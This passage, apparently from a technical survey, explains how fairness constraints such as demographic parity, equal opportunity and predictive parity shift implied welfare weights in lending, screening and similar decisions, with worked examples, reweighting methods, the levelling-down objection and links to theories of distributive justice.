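n_A and n_B are the numbers of people approved, not the numbers who applied. In group B, the new term is a bonus for applicants who are better than the average borrower and a penalty for those who are worse. In group A, it is the reverse.

The best rule in the example has cut-offs of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. The lender approves 750 people from A (75%) and 250 from B (25%), and 70% of borrowers in each group repay. The multiplier is 250. An applicant at A's cut-off is 0.3 below the average borrower, so the bonus is 0.3 × 250/750 = 0.1. An applicant at B's cut-off is 0.1 below that average, so the charge is 0.1 × 250/250 = 0.1. The average loan is worth 0.2 in both groups, so the lender's value is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200.

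The lender has equalised repayment rates by accepting weaker applicants from A and refusing applicants from B whom it previously approved. If B's borrowers had repaid more often than A's at the common cut-off, the same constraint would have moved loans towards B.

Corollary 1 in Kasy and Abebe generalizes this rule. The decision-maker selects a person when predicted merit minus cost exceeds λ times that selection's effect on the gap in average merit. The Lagrangian in their proof uses the opposite sign for λ from the corollary. This doesn't affect the result, since λ can be positive or negative, but using λ from one in the formula from the other would reverse the adjustment.

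A common cut-off can fail predictive parity because the constraint concerns the average person selected, whereas a profit-maximising lender sets its cut-off by the marginal one. Economists test for preferential discrimination by checking whether average outcomes are equal across groups, which they call a hit-rate test. Applied to the unconstrained lender in the example, this test would suggest that the lender favoured B, because B's borrowers default more often.

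Cut-offs are not always the best way to achieve predictive parity, but Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition under which they are. Before the constraint applies, the lowest repayment rate among any group's approved applicants must be at least as high as the highest repayment rate among all the applicants in any group. The example meets this condition because the lowest rate among approved applicants is 0.65 and the highest among all applicants is 0.6.

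When the condition fails, the best rule may refuse the strongest members of a group. Suppose 1,000 people in a large group all have a repayment probability of 0.6, while a small group has ten people at 0.9 and ten at 0.6. Predictive parity requires approved borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate, so the lender cannot approve anyone at 0.9 unless it refuses the entire large group. The lender earns the most by approving the large group and only the ten weaker members of the small one.

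In the formulas above, the terms in p_i for group A have a combined coefficient of 1 − ν/n_A, which is 2/3 in the lending example. If the lender approves few people from A and the multiplier is large, the coefficient becomes negative, and a higher repayment probability counts against an applicant from A.

### From cut-offs to welfare weights

The bonuses and charges are in the lender's units, so to convert them to welfare weights, the analyst has to specify what applicants gain from a loan. The simplest assumption here is that a loan gives everyone who repays it the same benefit and does nothing for those who default. An applicant's expected benefit from being selected is then proportional to p. This is a separate assumption about applicants' welfare, even though it uses the lender's prediction.

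Suppose also that everyone in a group has the same weight. A planner with a fixed number of loans approves an applicant when weight times benefit reaches some level k. At each group's cut-off the two are equal, so the weight is k divided by the cut-off, and

weight of B / weight of A = cut-off in A / cut-off in B

These weights reproduce every decision in the example, because anyone above their group's cut-off has a larger benefit than the person at the cut-off.

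| Constraint | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lender's value | Weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 212.5 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 200 | 1.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.562 | 0.429 | 54.7% | 46.4% | 206.9 | 1.31 |
| Predictive parity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 75% | 25% | 200 | 0.67 |

Demographic parity and predictive parity cost the lender the same amount, but demographic parity moves 125 loans from group A to group B, while predictive parity moves 125 from B to A.

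Hu and Chen suggest adding up individual weights to find each group's share of the total. Before any constraint, group B has 50% of the weight. Its share is 60% under demographic parity, 57% under equal opportunity and 40% under predictive parity.

The lender makes about 1,011 loans under equal opportunity and 1,000 under every other rule in the table, so the planner who matches equal opportunity has a slightly larger budget.

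The ratios also depend on the assumed benefits. Suppose a loan does twice as much for members of B as for members of A with the same repayment probability, perhaps because members of B have fewer alternatives. The unconstrained lender's common cut-off then implies that B has half of A's weight, since a planner with equal weights would lend more to B. Demographic parity raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. An analyst who assumed equal benefits would say that the constraint favours B, while one who assumed that B gains twice as much would say that it partly corrects a bias towards A. Both would find that it multiplies B's relative weight by 1.5.

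Scaling one group's benefits up or down doesn't change the factor of 1.5, because it affects the ratio equally before and after the constraint. But the factor does depend on how benefits vary with repayment. If a borrower gains 3 from repaying a loan and loses 1 from defaulting, the expected benefit is 4p − 1, which is 1.4 at A's new cut-off and 0.6 at B's. The constraint then multiplies B's relative weight by about 2.3.

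If everybody instead gained the same amount from a loan regardless of their chance of repaying, weights that are constant within groups would show no shift. The lender approves some members of each group and refuses others, so each loan would have to add the same k to welfare, as in Hu and Chen's Proposition 2, and the ratio of the groups' weights would be 1 with or without the constraint. The analyst would have to let weights vary with the repayment probability to detect a difference.

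A parity constraint has no fixed set of welfare weights either. If the repayment probabilities in B improved to range from 0.1 to 0.9, demographic parity would produce cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.45, and the weight ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.22. The same rule would redistribute less because the groups would be more alike.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a related result about collecting data on the preferences of different groups. When each group must reach a required level of utility, some best allocation is also the best choice under positive weights that are constant within each group. The paper adds that these weights may depend on the particular case and on the requirements. Their existence therefore doesn't mean that a decision-maker could choose them in advance and apply them everywhere.

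### Group size and tolerance

When the groups differ in size, demographic parity moves the cut-off further in the smaller one. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derive the exact rule for the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap in selection rates within a chosen tolerance. For groups 1 and 0, making up shares p_1 and p_0 of the population, the cut-offs are

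1/2 + t/(2p_1) and 1/2 − t/(2p_0)

where t is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. Dividing by a group's share makes the shift smaller for the larger group. Moving a large group's cut-off changes many decisions, and the lender loses more from each small movement.

Suppose A had 3,000 applicants and B still had 1,000, with the same spread of repayment probabilities. Under demographic parity, the cut-offs would be 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B, because A's cut-off would move only a third as far as B's. Both groups' approval rate would be 56.25%. The weight of B relative to A would be 1.57 instead of 1.5, though B's share of the total weight would be smaller because it has fewer members.

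*Yielding Fairness* (2026), which studies ranking, also divides by the group's share of the population. It uses one multiplier for a limit on a group's own level and another for a limit on the gap between groups. The formula adds the two, with a sign that depends on the group, before dividing.

A constraint shifts weights only if it changes a decision. In the lending example, the original gap in approval rates is 25 percentage points, so a constraint that allows a gap of 30 points would have a multiplier of zero and leave the weights unchanged. Allowing a gap of only 12.5 points would move the cut-offs to 0.55 and 0.45, cost the lender about 3.1, and raise B's relative weight to 1.22. Closing the remaining half of the gap would cost another 9.4.

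*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that, for a class of constraints that includes demographic parity and equal opportunity, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The lender first changes decisions about people close to the original cut-off, because it loses little by doing so. Later reductions require decisions that it considers clearly wrong.

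### Reweighting the training data

The derivations above assume that the lender knows every applicant's repayment probability. In practice the lender has to train a classifier, and researchers worked out how to include the multipliers in training well before the recent work on exact cut-offs. In 2012, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published an early method that reweights past cases to remove the statistical link between group and outcome.

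Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this idea into a general procedure. It works with any training method that can treat some mistakes as more costly than others:

1. Put a price on each violation of the constraint.
2. Convert the prices into an extra cost or discount for approving each person in the training data.
3. Train a classifier on those costs.
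4. Measure the remaining gaps, raise the price of the constraints that the classifiers so far violate most, and train again.

The penalties for violating the constraint are multipliers, and repeated training is a way to find their correct values. The final classifier uses one of the trained classifiers, chosen at random, for each decision, because a mixture can sometimes satisfy the constraint with less loss of accuracy than any single classifier.

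For demographic parity with two groups, the adjustments must cancel out when multiplied by the groups' shares of the data. In the lending example, let each mistake cost 1. Adding 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in A and subtracting 0.2 for anyone in B reproduces the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4. The same result comes from counting past cases unequally:

| Past case | Weight in training, group A | Weight in training, group B |
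|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Defaulted | 1.2 | 0.8 |

At B's cut-off of 0.4, the expected loss from wrongly refusing an applicant (0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48) equals the expected loss from wrongly approving one (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), so neither decision is better.

Training weights differ from welfare weights. The training weight of 1.2 on defaulters from A makes lending to them count as a worse mistake, so the classifier is more reluctant to approve people like them. It doesn't mean that their well-being counts for more. Good payers in B and A have training weights of 1.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.5. This equals the welfare ratio only because the two cut-offs are equally far from one half. With 3,000 applicants in A, the training ratio would be 1.44 and the welfare ratio 1.57.

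Agarwal and colleagues tested the procedure on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations in the Netherlands. It generally matched or beat earlier methods, and on most of the data sets removing the disparity had little effect on accuracy. The procedure works for demographic parity and equal opportunity because their rates are calculated over groups fixed in advance, such as all applicants in B or all good payers in B. It does not work for predictive parity, whose rates are calculated over the people the classifier selects.

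Retraining with different costs, resampling the data and setting separate cut-offs can all lead to the same decisions. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for the constraints they cover, each method can recover the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the method alone how far the welfare weights have moved. In practice, the three methods can still produce different decisions because each relies on estimates from limited data.

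### Several groups, and groups the lender cannot see

With more than two groups, each group has its own multiplier. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the best classifier when fairness must hold, within some tolerance, across several characteristics, such as race and gender.

Under demographic parity, the adjustments again cancel out across the population. Suppose the lending example had a third group, C, with 1,000 applicants and repayment probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The lender would already approve half of them at the common cut-off of 0.5, so parity would leave C's cut-off unchanged while still moving A's to 0.6 and B's to 0.4. Members of A would lose welfare weight relative to C, and members of B would gain it.

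The analyst also has to choose the groups. Two characteristics with two values each define four combined groups, and Yang and colleagues mainly study constraints on these combinations. Requiring parity for race and gender separately is weaker, because it can leave a gap for, say, women of one race. With separate requirements, each applicant's adjustment is the sum of one term for race and another for gender, so an applicant can gain from one term and lose from the other.

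Lenders are often not allowed to use group membership when they make decisions. The adjustment then depends on the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, given their other features. Suppose the adjustment is +0.1 for B and −0.1 for A, and an applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to B, given their postcode and work history. The lender adds 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the value of approving that person, whichever group they belong to.

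The extra welfare weight now goes to people who resemble members of B, including some members of A, while members of B with unusual features may receive little of it or even have their weight reduced. Because some of the extra weight goes to members of A, the lender will usually need larger adjustments to close the same gap.

Yang and colleagues also cover constraints on the ratio of two rates instead of the difference between them. One example is the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the two-group lending example, B's approval rate is only 60% of A's. To reach 80% with the least loss of value, the lender subtracts 0.049 from the value of each approval in A and adds 0.061 to the value of each one in B, so the two adjustments no longer cancel out. The cut-offs become about 0.549 for A and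 0.439 for B, the lender's value is 208.7, and B's relative weight is 1.25.

### The same multipliers in welfare problems

A lender maximises its own profit, so the analyst needs a second step to convert multipliers into welfare weights. That step is shorter when the decision-maker already maximises people's welfare.

Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, considers an agency that has to decide which unemployed people to train. It wants the largest total benefit, but it has a limited budget and must train at least a certain share of the population. The best rule is to train a person with features x when

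τ(x) − λ c(x) + ν ≥ 0

τ(x) is the expected benefit, c(x) is the cost of training, λ is the shadow price of the budget, and ν is the shadow price of the coverage requirement. The requirement applies to the population as a whole rather than to each group, so ν is the same bonus for everyone.

A bonus ν that everyone receives doesn't change the order of priority if training costs the same for everyone, but it can if costs vary. The agency then in effect ranks people by (τ + ν)/c, so the bonus matters more for people who are cheaper to train. Suppose one person would gain 10 at a cost of 4 and another would gain 2 at a cost of 1. Without the bonus, the first has priority, with 2.5 units of benefit per unit of cost against 2. A bonus of 1 changes these ratios to 2.75 and 3, which gives the second person priority. A separate coverage requirement for each group would give each group its own ν,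 much like the bonuses under demographic parity.

The translation is most direct when the constraint itself concerns welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to design an AI model whose behaviour affects people with conflicting preferences. Their planner maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weight w_n on person n, but must keep each person above a minimum level. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum without any minimum, in which person n has the effective weight

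w_n + η_n

The multiplier η_n is zero for anyone whose minimum makes no difference to the solution. If two people start with weights of 0.5 and protecting the second requires a multiplier of 0.2, their effective weights are 0.5 and 0.7. The planner then pursues what Wojtowicz and colleagues call an "effective welfare direction", which gives more weight to the people who need protection. The same reasoning applies to groups.

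A requirement that two groups have equal welfare would add weight to one group and subtract it from the other. If the constraint's multiplier is large enough, the second group's weight could fall below zero. A minimum welfare level, by contrast, only adds weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested minimum welfare levels using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from AI language models. When the planner maximised total welfare without a minimum, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The minimum levels prevented this, but average welfare fell as the planner raised the minimums. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

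## Checking who gains and who loses

In the lending example, demographic parity raised group B's welfare weight to 1.5 times group A's, and B received 125 more loans. The higher weight did not guarantee those loans, because a welfare weight measures a group's priority relative to the other group. B's relative weight can rise while the lender approves fewer people from both groups. Extra loans also help B only if they leave the borrowers better off. An analyst therefore has to check each group's outcomes separately from the weights.

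### Following decisions as the constraint tightens

In their 2020 paper, Hu and Chen calculate each group's approval rate at every value of the tolerance ε. Their classifier is a soft-margin support vector machine. It looks for a boundary that leaves a margin between itself and the applicants on each side, and it pays a penalty for each applicant who falls short of that margin. With outcomes y coded as +1 and −1, training solves

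minimise ½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i(θ·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here θ·x_i + b is applicant i's score, ξ_i is the shortfall, and C is the price of each unit of shortfall.

A constraint on approval rates would make this problem hard to solve, so Hu and Chen use a substitute from Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues. It limits the covariance between group membership z and the score:

|(1/n) Σ (z_i − z̄)(θ·x_i + b)| ≤ ε

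If the groups make up shares q and 1 − q of the applicants, this covariance equals q(1 − q) times the gap between their average scores. The constraint therefore narrows the gap in average scores, which is only loosely related to approval rates. For example, training can narrow the gap by lowering the scores of men who are far above the cut-off, without approving any more women.

Hu and Chen then track the multiplier μ_i on each applicant's margin condition. It is 0 for applicants safely beyond the margin on the correct side, C for applicants who fall short of it, and between 0 and C for applicants exactly on it. They prove that each μ_i is piecewise linear in ε, with breakpoints where an applicant reaches or leaves the margin. From any starting value of ε, the analyst can calculate how far ε can move before the next breakpoint, update the multipliers, and repeat. Tracing the whole path takes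 about as much computation as training a single support vector machine.

According to Hu and Chen, nobody's decision changes between breakpoints, so tightening the constraint there raises the lender's loss without helping either group. At a breakpoint, a tighter constraint may turn one approval into a refusal. That lowers the approval rate of the person's group, leaves the other group's rate the same, and doesn't reduce the lender's loss, so the looser constraint was better. Over several such breakpoints in a row, both groups can lose. Hu and Chen conclude that someone who always prefers a tighter constraint (a smaller ε) will sometimes choose a Pareto-dominated outcome.

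Hu and Chen treat all applicants with μ_i = C as wrongly classified, but some are classified correctly and only fall inside the margin. For example, a good payer with a score of 0.4 gets a loan because the cut-off is 0, but falls short of the margin at 1. If the score drops below 0, the lender refuses this person while μ_i stays at C. Decisions can therefore change between breakpoints. The analyst can find these changes by calculating where each score crosses zero, because the scores are also linear in ε between breakpoints. The conclusion still holds, since a stricter constraint that pushes just one approved applicant below zero produces the same kind of loss.

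Hu and Chen applied the method to the Adult data set of American census records, imagining a lender that approves people the classifier predicts will earn more than $50,000. The constraint stops binding near ε = 0.175, so loosening the tolerance further has no effect. As ε falls below that value, women as a group tend to gain approvals and men tend to lose them. Neither trend is steady, and some reductions in ε lower both groups' approval rates. Hu and Chen point out that the outcome near ε = 0.045 Pareto-dominates the one near ε = 0.015. Their published algorithm counts approvals from the multipliers, so a direct count from the scores might change these values somewhat.

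### Positive weights behind a dominated outcome

A planner with positive welfare weights would never choose a Pareto-dominated outcome if the better one were available. Yet positive weights can support almost any classifier's decisions, as an earlier section explained. The two results are compatible because Hu and Chen let the planner approve only as many loans as the classifier did. If a constraint reduces approvals from 100 to 76, the weights therefore can't reflect the loss of the other 24.

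The lending example contains a loss of this kind. Demographic parity costs the lender 12.5 and leads to 500 loans for each group. For the same 12.5, the lender could leave A's cut-off at 0.5 and lower B's to about 0.36. Group A would keep its 625 loans, and B would get about 552. If every loan benefits the person who receives it, both groups are better off than under parity and the lender is no worse off. This policy violates parity because the approval rates would be 62.5% for A and 55.2% for B.

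The weights show the loss if the analyst holds the lender's value fixed instead of the number of loans. Under parity, approving one more person from A would raise the lender's value by 0.1, enough to offset the lender's loss from approving one more person from B. A planner who makes neither loan must regard the loan to A as harmful. If all loans are equally beneficial, A's implied weight is negative and equal in size to B's positive weight.

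A simpler example leaves out the lender. Two groups of equal size, A and B, each start with a weight of 1. A's utility can be at most 0.8, and B's can be at most 0.4 plus a quarter of A's, perhaps because profits from lending to A help fund loans to B. Total utility is highest when A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.6. Parity requires both groups to have the same utility, u, which is highest when u = 0.4 + 0.25u. Each group then gets about 0.533, so both are worse off.

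To find the weights that parity implies, let λ be the multiplier on the gap between the groups. It changes A's weight to 1 − λ and B's to 1 + λ. At the parity outcome, one more unit of utility for A would allow B another quarter of a unit, and the planner must be indifferent to this change:

(1 − λ) + 0.25(1 + λ) = 0

This gives λ = 1.67, so A's weight is −0.67 and B's is 2.67. The table compares this case with two others in which A's utility is also at most 0.8.

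| Most that B can have | Best total (A, B) | Parity (A, B) | Implied weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 minus half of A's utility | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| 0.6, whatever A has | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 2 |
| 0.4 plus a quarter of A's utility | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.53, 0.53 | −0.67, 2.67 |

B's weight is largest in the only case where parity makes B worse off. A's weight is positive when its loss helps B, zero when its loss doesn't affect B, and negative when its loss hurts B too. The multiplier is also the total utility lost per unit of gap closed. In the last row, the total falls by 0.33 to close a gap of 0.2, a rate of 1.67. A's weight is negative when this rate exceeds 1.

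A floor under B's utility, like the minimum levels discussed earlier, can only add to B's weight, so it never makes a weight negative. In the last two rows, a floor of up to 0.6 changes nothing, and a higher floor is impossible to meet. In the first row, a floor of 0.6 gives the same outcome as parity, with weights of 1 and 2.

A floor can also protect the better-off group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, which prevents a decision-maker from closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off. This protection may require a larger budget. In an application to environmental policy, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) reports that the policy with the least disparity reduced the benefit to the group with less poverty. Guaranteeing that group the benefit it would have received from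 a welfare-maximising policy with a 20% budget required a budget of at least 30% and left a larger disparity than the policy without the guarantee.

### Equalising the wrong benefit

A constraint can also harm the group it is meant to help when the regulator misjudges what people gain. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) treats parity constraints as requiring equal welfare under an assumed utility function. Demographic parity corresponds to assuming that everybody gains equally, and equal opportunity to assuming that only good payers gain.

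Equal opportunity backfires in one example. Each group has 84 applicants, 28 of each of three types, with the numbers scaled up to avoid fractions of people. The bank gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 2 when one defaults, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. In group A, two types have a 75% chance of repaying and the third has a 25% chance. In group B, one type always repays and the other two never do. The bank therefore lends to 56 people in A and 28 in B.

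If everybody benefits equally from a loan, B is the disadvantaged group. But under equal opportunity, A is the group that is behind, because the bank has approved all 28 of B's good payers and only 42 of A's 49. The bank could close the gap by lending to A's third type, at a cost of 35, or by refusing four of B's good payers, at a cost of 4. It chooses the cheaper option, so B gets 24 loans instead of 28 and A gains nothing.

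Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that if the assumed and actual utilities agree on which group is worse off before the constraint, the constraint does not harm that group, and everyone in it who already had a loan keeps it. The bank's revenue from each group is highest at the welfare level the bank would choose without the constraint, and falls on either side. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two groups' original levels, so the worse-off group's welfare rises. A regulator who is unsure of the utilities can still rely on this result if the gap between the groups' assumed welfare is wide enough. For example, if the assumed benefits are within a factor of 1.5 of the actual ones, it is enough for one group's assumed welfare to be more than 2.25 times the other's.

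This guarantee rests on different assumptions from the results on the Adult data, so the two need not conflict. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the bank knows every applicant's chance of repaying, can treat the groups differently, and equalises welfare exactly. Hu and Chen's classifier uses the same boundary for everybody and only limits a covariance. The guarantee also compares having the constraint with having none, whereas Hu and Chen compare neighbouring levels of strictness. When assumed and actual benefits differ, the proof also requires that loans benefit every type of applicant on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that no rational person would apply for a loan they expected to harm them.

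### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Borrowers can misjudge their chances of repaying, and a default damages their credit. In 2018, most research on parity constraints still looked at decisions at a single moment. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied how lending would change a group's credit scores afterwards in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same on average. They plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that gets loans. This outcome curve rises at first, as the strongest applicants borrow and repay, then peaks and falls, and can drop below zero.

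Suppose that in the lending example repayment raises a borrower's score by 1 and default lowers it by 1. On average, a loan then raises the scores of people with a repayment probability above 0.5 and lowers the scores of people below it. Without a constraint, the lender makes 375 loans in B, which raise the group's combined score by 112.5. Demographic parity adds 125 loans to people with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, who lose 0.1 each on average, so the combined gain falls to 100. If the lender approved 75% of B, the gains and losses would cancel out.

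Under these assumptions, the extra loans made under demographic parity have negative selection benefits, and no positive welfare weight can justify them. An analyst who assumed that every loan benefits the borrower would instead conclude that parity had helped B.

Liu and colleagues assume that default is relatively worse for the bank than for the borrower, since the bank loses the whole loan but earns only interest on repayment. Any borrower the bank expects to profit from therefore also benefits on average, so a bank without fairness constraints never lowers a group's average credit score. A bank under demographic parity or equal opportunity may lower it. The risk is greatest when the protected group is small, because the bank then closes the gap mainly by lending more to that group rather than less to the majority.

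Liu and colleagues found no general ranking of the two constraints. Equal opportunity can avoid harm where demographic parity causes it, and vice versa. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group below its unconstrained level. This happens when the unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its good payers, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example. If a bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends that group too little, which leaves more room for a constraint to help.

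*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) reports that, in a simulation based on credit data, demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left everyone better off. Without any constraint, the advantaged group improved while the disadvantaged group stagnated.

Valdrighi and colleagues later adapted Liu and colleagues' model to ask when a fairer policy is also better for the lender. They judge each policy by the population it produces, since a borrower who repays becomes a safer customer next time. Their main result uses the Rawlsian measure described earlier, which never lowers either group's approval rate. It assumes that lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person, on average, less costly to serve than refusing would. Under that assumption, some larger weight on fairness does better than any very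 small one, with no loss to the lender or to fairness.

Their simulations used American credit scores for Black and white consumers. The lender gained 1 from repayment and lost 5 from default, so it broke even at a repayment probability of five sixths. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. When repayment raised the score by 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, did worse than some larger weight. When repayment raised it by 150 points, that threshold was 0.27. In the 75-point case, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if their chance of repaying is above two thirds, so a lender that requires five sixths refuses many people whom a loan would help.

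A measure that penalises any gap between the groups gave a less favourable result. It also led the lender to raise the cut-off for white applicants, who were 88% of the sample, and the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants. The lender's loss after deployment was lowest when fairness was given no weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender can appear to benefit while its borrowers suffer. In one simulation, applicants' scores could only fall, and the lender cared about making accurate predictions. Extra lending led Black applicants to default, which lowered their scores. The lender's accuracy then improved because it could correctly refuse more of these applicants. A lender that cared about profit gained nothing from the same change.

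### Diabetes screening and rides to court

Diabetes screening is a clearer case of harm to both groups, because it takes patients' time and money and helps only those at sufficient risk. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk for about 18,000 Americans from survey data. Based on earlier research, it assumes that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Screening everyone above this threshold means screening 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients.

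Equal screening rates would require a threshold of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5% would then undergo screening that does them more harm than good on average, while Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss screening that would help them. Equalising the share of diabetics whom screening misses leads to nearly the same thresholds, 0.9% and 2.5%, and does similar harm. Neither constraint transfers any benefit from one group to the other, because the health system can afford to screen everyone who would benefit.

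Removing race from the risk model also hurts both groups. The model then underestimates Asian patients' risk, so nearly 14% of them would miss screening they should have, and overestimates white patients' risk, so about 9% of them would get screening they should not. The effect of hiding group membership is harder to predict when people respond to the algorithm. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) describes their earlier hiring model, in which hiding group membership can help applicants and the employer, harm both, or help one and harm the other.

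When a budget is limited, equalizing rates can benefit one group at another's expense. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court, where missing a hearing can lead to jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city spends $10,000 to get as many additional people to court as possible, 730 attend, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduces attendance to 710. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% chose the policy with the most appearances, and the most common choice was to split the rides equally. These respondents were willing to give up some appearances for a more even distribution, a preference that positive welfare weights can represent. The thresholds that equalize diabetes screening can't be defended this way, because each group does worse than with the common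 threshold.

### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If that view is right, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect even when it helps nobody. The critics of equality whom Parfit describes find this absurd. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods routinely level down, and that their developers rarely intend it.

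They trace the problem to the fact that demographic parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't set the rate. A lender can satisfy it by approving everyone, no one, or the same share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint, which, as in the lending example, approves more people in the worse-off group and fewer in the better-off one. Raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's original approval rate would require changing decisions about which the classifier is more confident.

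Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first label more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too numerous to accept, developers can still close it by labelling some high-risk white patients as low risk. Doctors then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

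To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult data. Under each of the three constraints they tried, the toolkit raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's. This alone doesn't establish levelling down, because one group gained and the other's loss may have been necessary for that gain. In the lending example the loss wasn't necessary, because the lender could have given both groups more loans at the same cost. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a stronger result from Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in correct detections by lowering the average detection rate of every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides such losses.

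Defenders of parity can reply that a gap may be objectionable in itself. Hu and Chen accept this and say that reducing a gap can matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's utility. But they want anyone who relies on this reason to state it, so that people are not harmed merely to satisfy a metric.

The reply can mean that the gap harms people, or that the gap is bad even if it harms nobody. As an example of the first, if employers hire whoever has the best qualifications, extra training for group A reduces B's chances of a job. Removing that training then benefits B, so it isn't levelling down, and the analyst should include the effect in B's utility. No set of positive weights on people's utilities can express the second view, which needs a separate term for the gap. The multiplier shows how large that term must be. In the last row of the table above, parity is the best choice only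 for someone who would give up at least 1.67 units of total utility to narrow the gap by one, even though the worse-off group bears part of the loss.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues draw a related distinction between constraints as ends and constraints as means. Someone who values equal treatment as a moral rule would have to weigh evidence that a constraint harms both groups, but could still support it. The same evidence gives a reason to drop the constraint if it was adopted to help a disadvantaged group.

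Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. They argue that it can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity between groups, damaging the relationships equality is supposed to protect. Developers also seldom collect the evidence needed to defend it, such as who loses and what the smaller gap achieves. The case against it is strongest in medicine, where the value of finding a patient's cancer doesn't depend on how many cancers doctors find in other groups.

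## Matching the weights to theories of distributive justice

Under demographic parity, a member of group B in the lending example counts 1.5 times as much as a member of group A. Whether that ratio is defensible depends on the reason for it. Theories of distributive justice give different reasons, and each implies a different pattern of welfare weights. Most of these patterns depend on how well off people are, so the analyst needs each person's utility level as well as their selection benefit.

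### The pattern each theory implies

| Theory | Pattern of weights | What would count against a match |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: equal gains matter equally | Equal for everybody | Decisions that no common weight can justify |
| Prioritarian: a gain matters more if the recipient is worse off | Fall as utility rises | A higher weight on a better-off person, or different weights on equally well-off people |
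| Maximin: only the position of the worst off matters | All on the worst off | Passing over the worst off when selection would have helped them |
| Egalitarian: gaps between people are bad | Depend on the size of the gap | Weights that stay the same as the gap widens or closes |
| Desert-based: people should get what they have earned | Rise with merit | Different weights on equally deserving people |

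In the earlier example, a lender with two loans to make approved Carla and David and refused Elena and Farid. David's weight had to be at least four times Elena's, so the weights cannot be utilitarian, however well off the applicants are.

The other theories need more information. Suppose that without a loan David's utility is 1, Carla's is 2, Farid's is 5 and Elena's is 8. In that case the lender helped the two worst-off applicants, as a prioritarian might. Maximin explains only David's loan, which raises the lowest utility from 1 to 2. The lowest utility stays at 2 whoever gets the other loan. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest utilities, so it would pick Carla.

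If David's utility were 8 and Elena's were 1, the same decisions would contradict both prioritarianism and maximin. They might still fit a desert-based view if David and Carla were the most likely to repay and the analyst accepts repayment as a measure of what people deserve. To distinguish a desert-based view from prioritarianism, the analyst has to look at people who are badly off but undeserving, or well off but deserving. Even a good match with the desert-based view is weak evidence of the lender's motives, because a lender interested only in profit would also favour people who are likely to repay.

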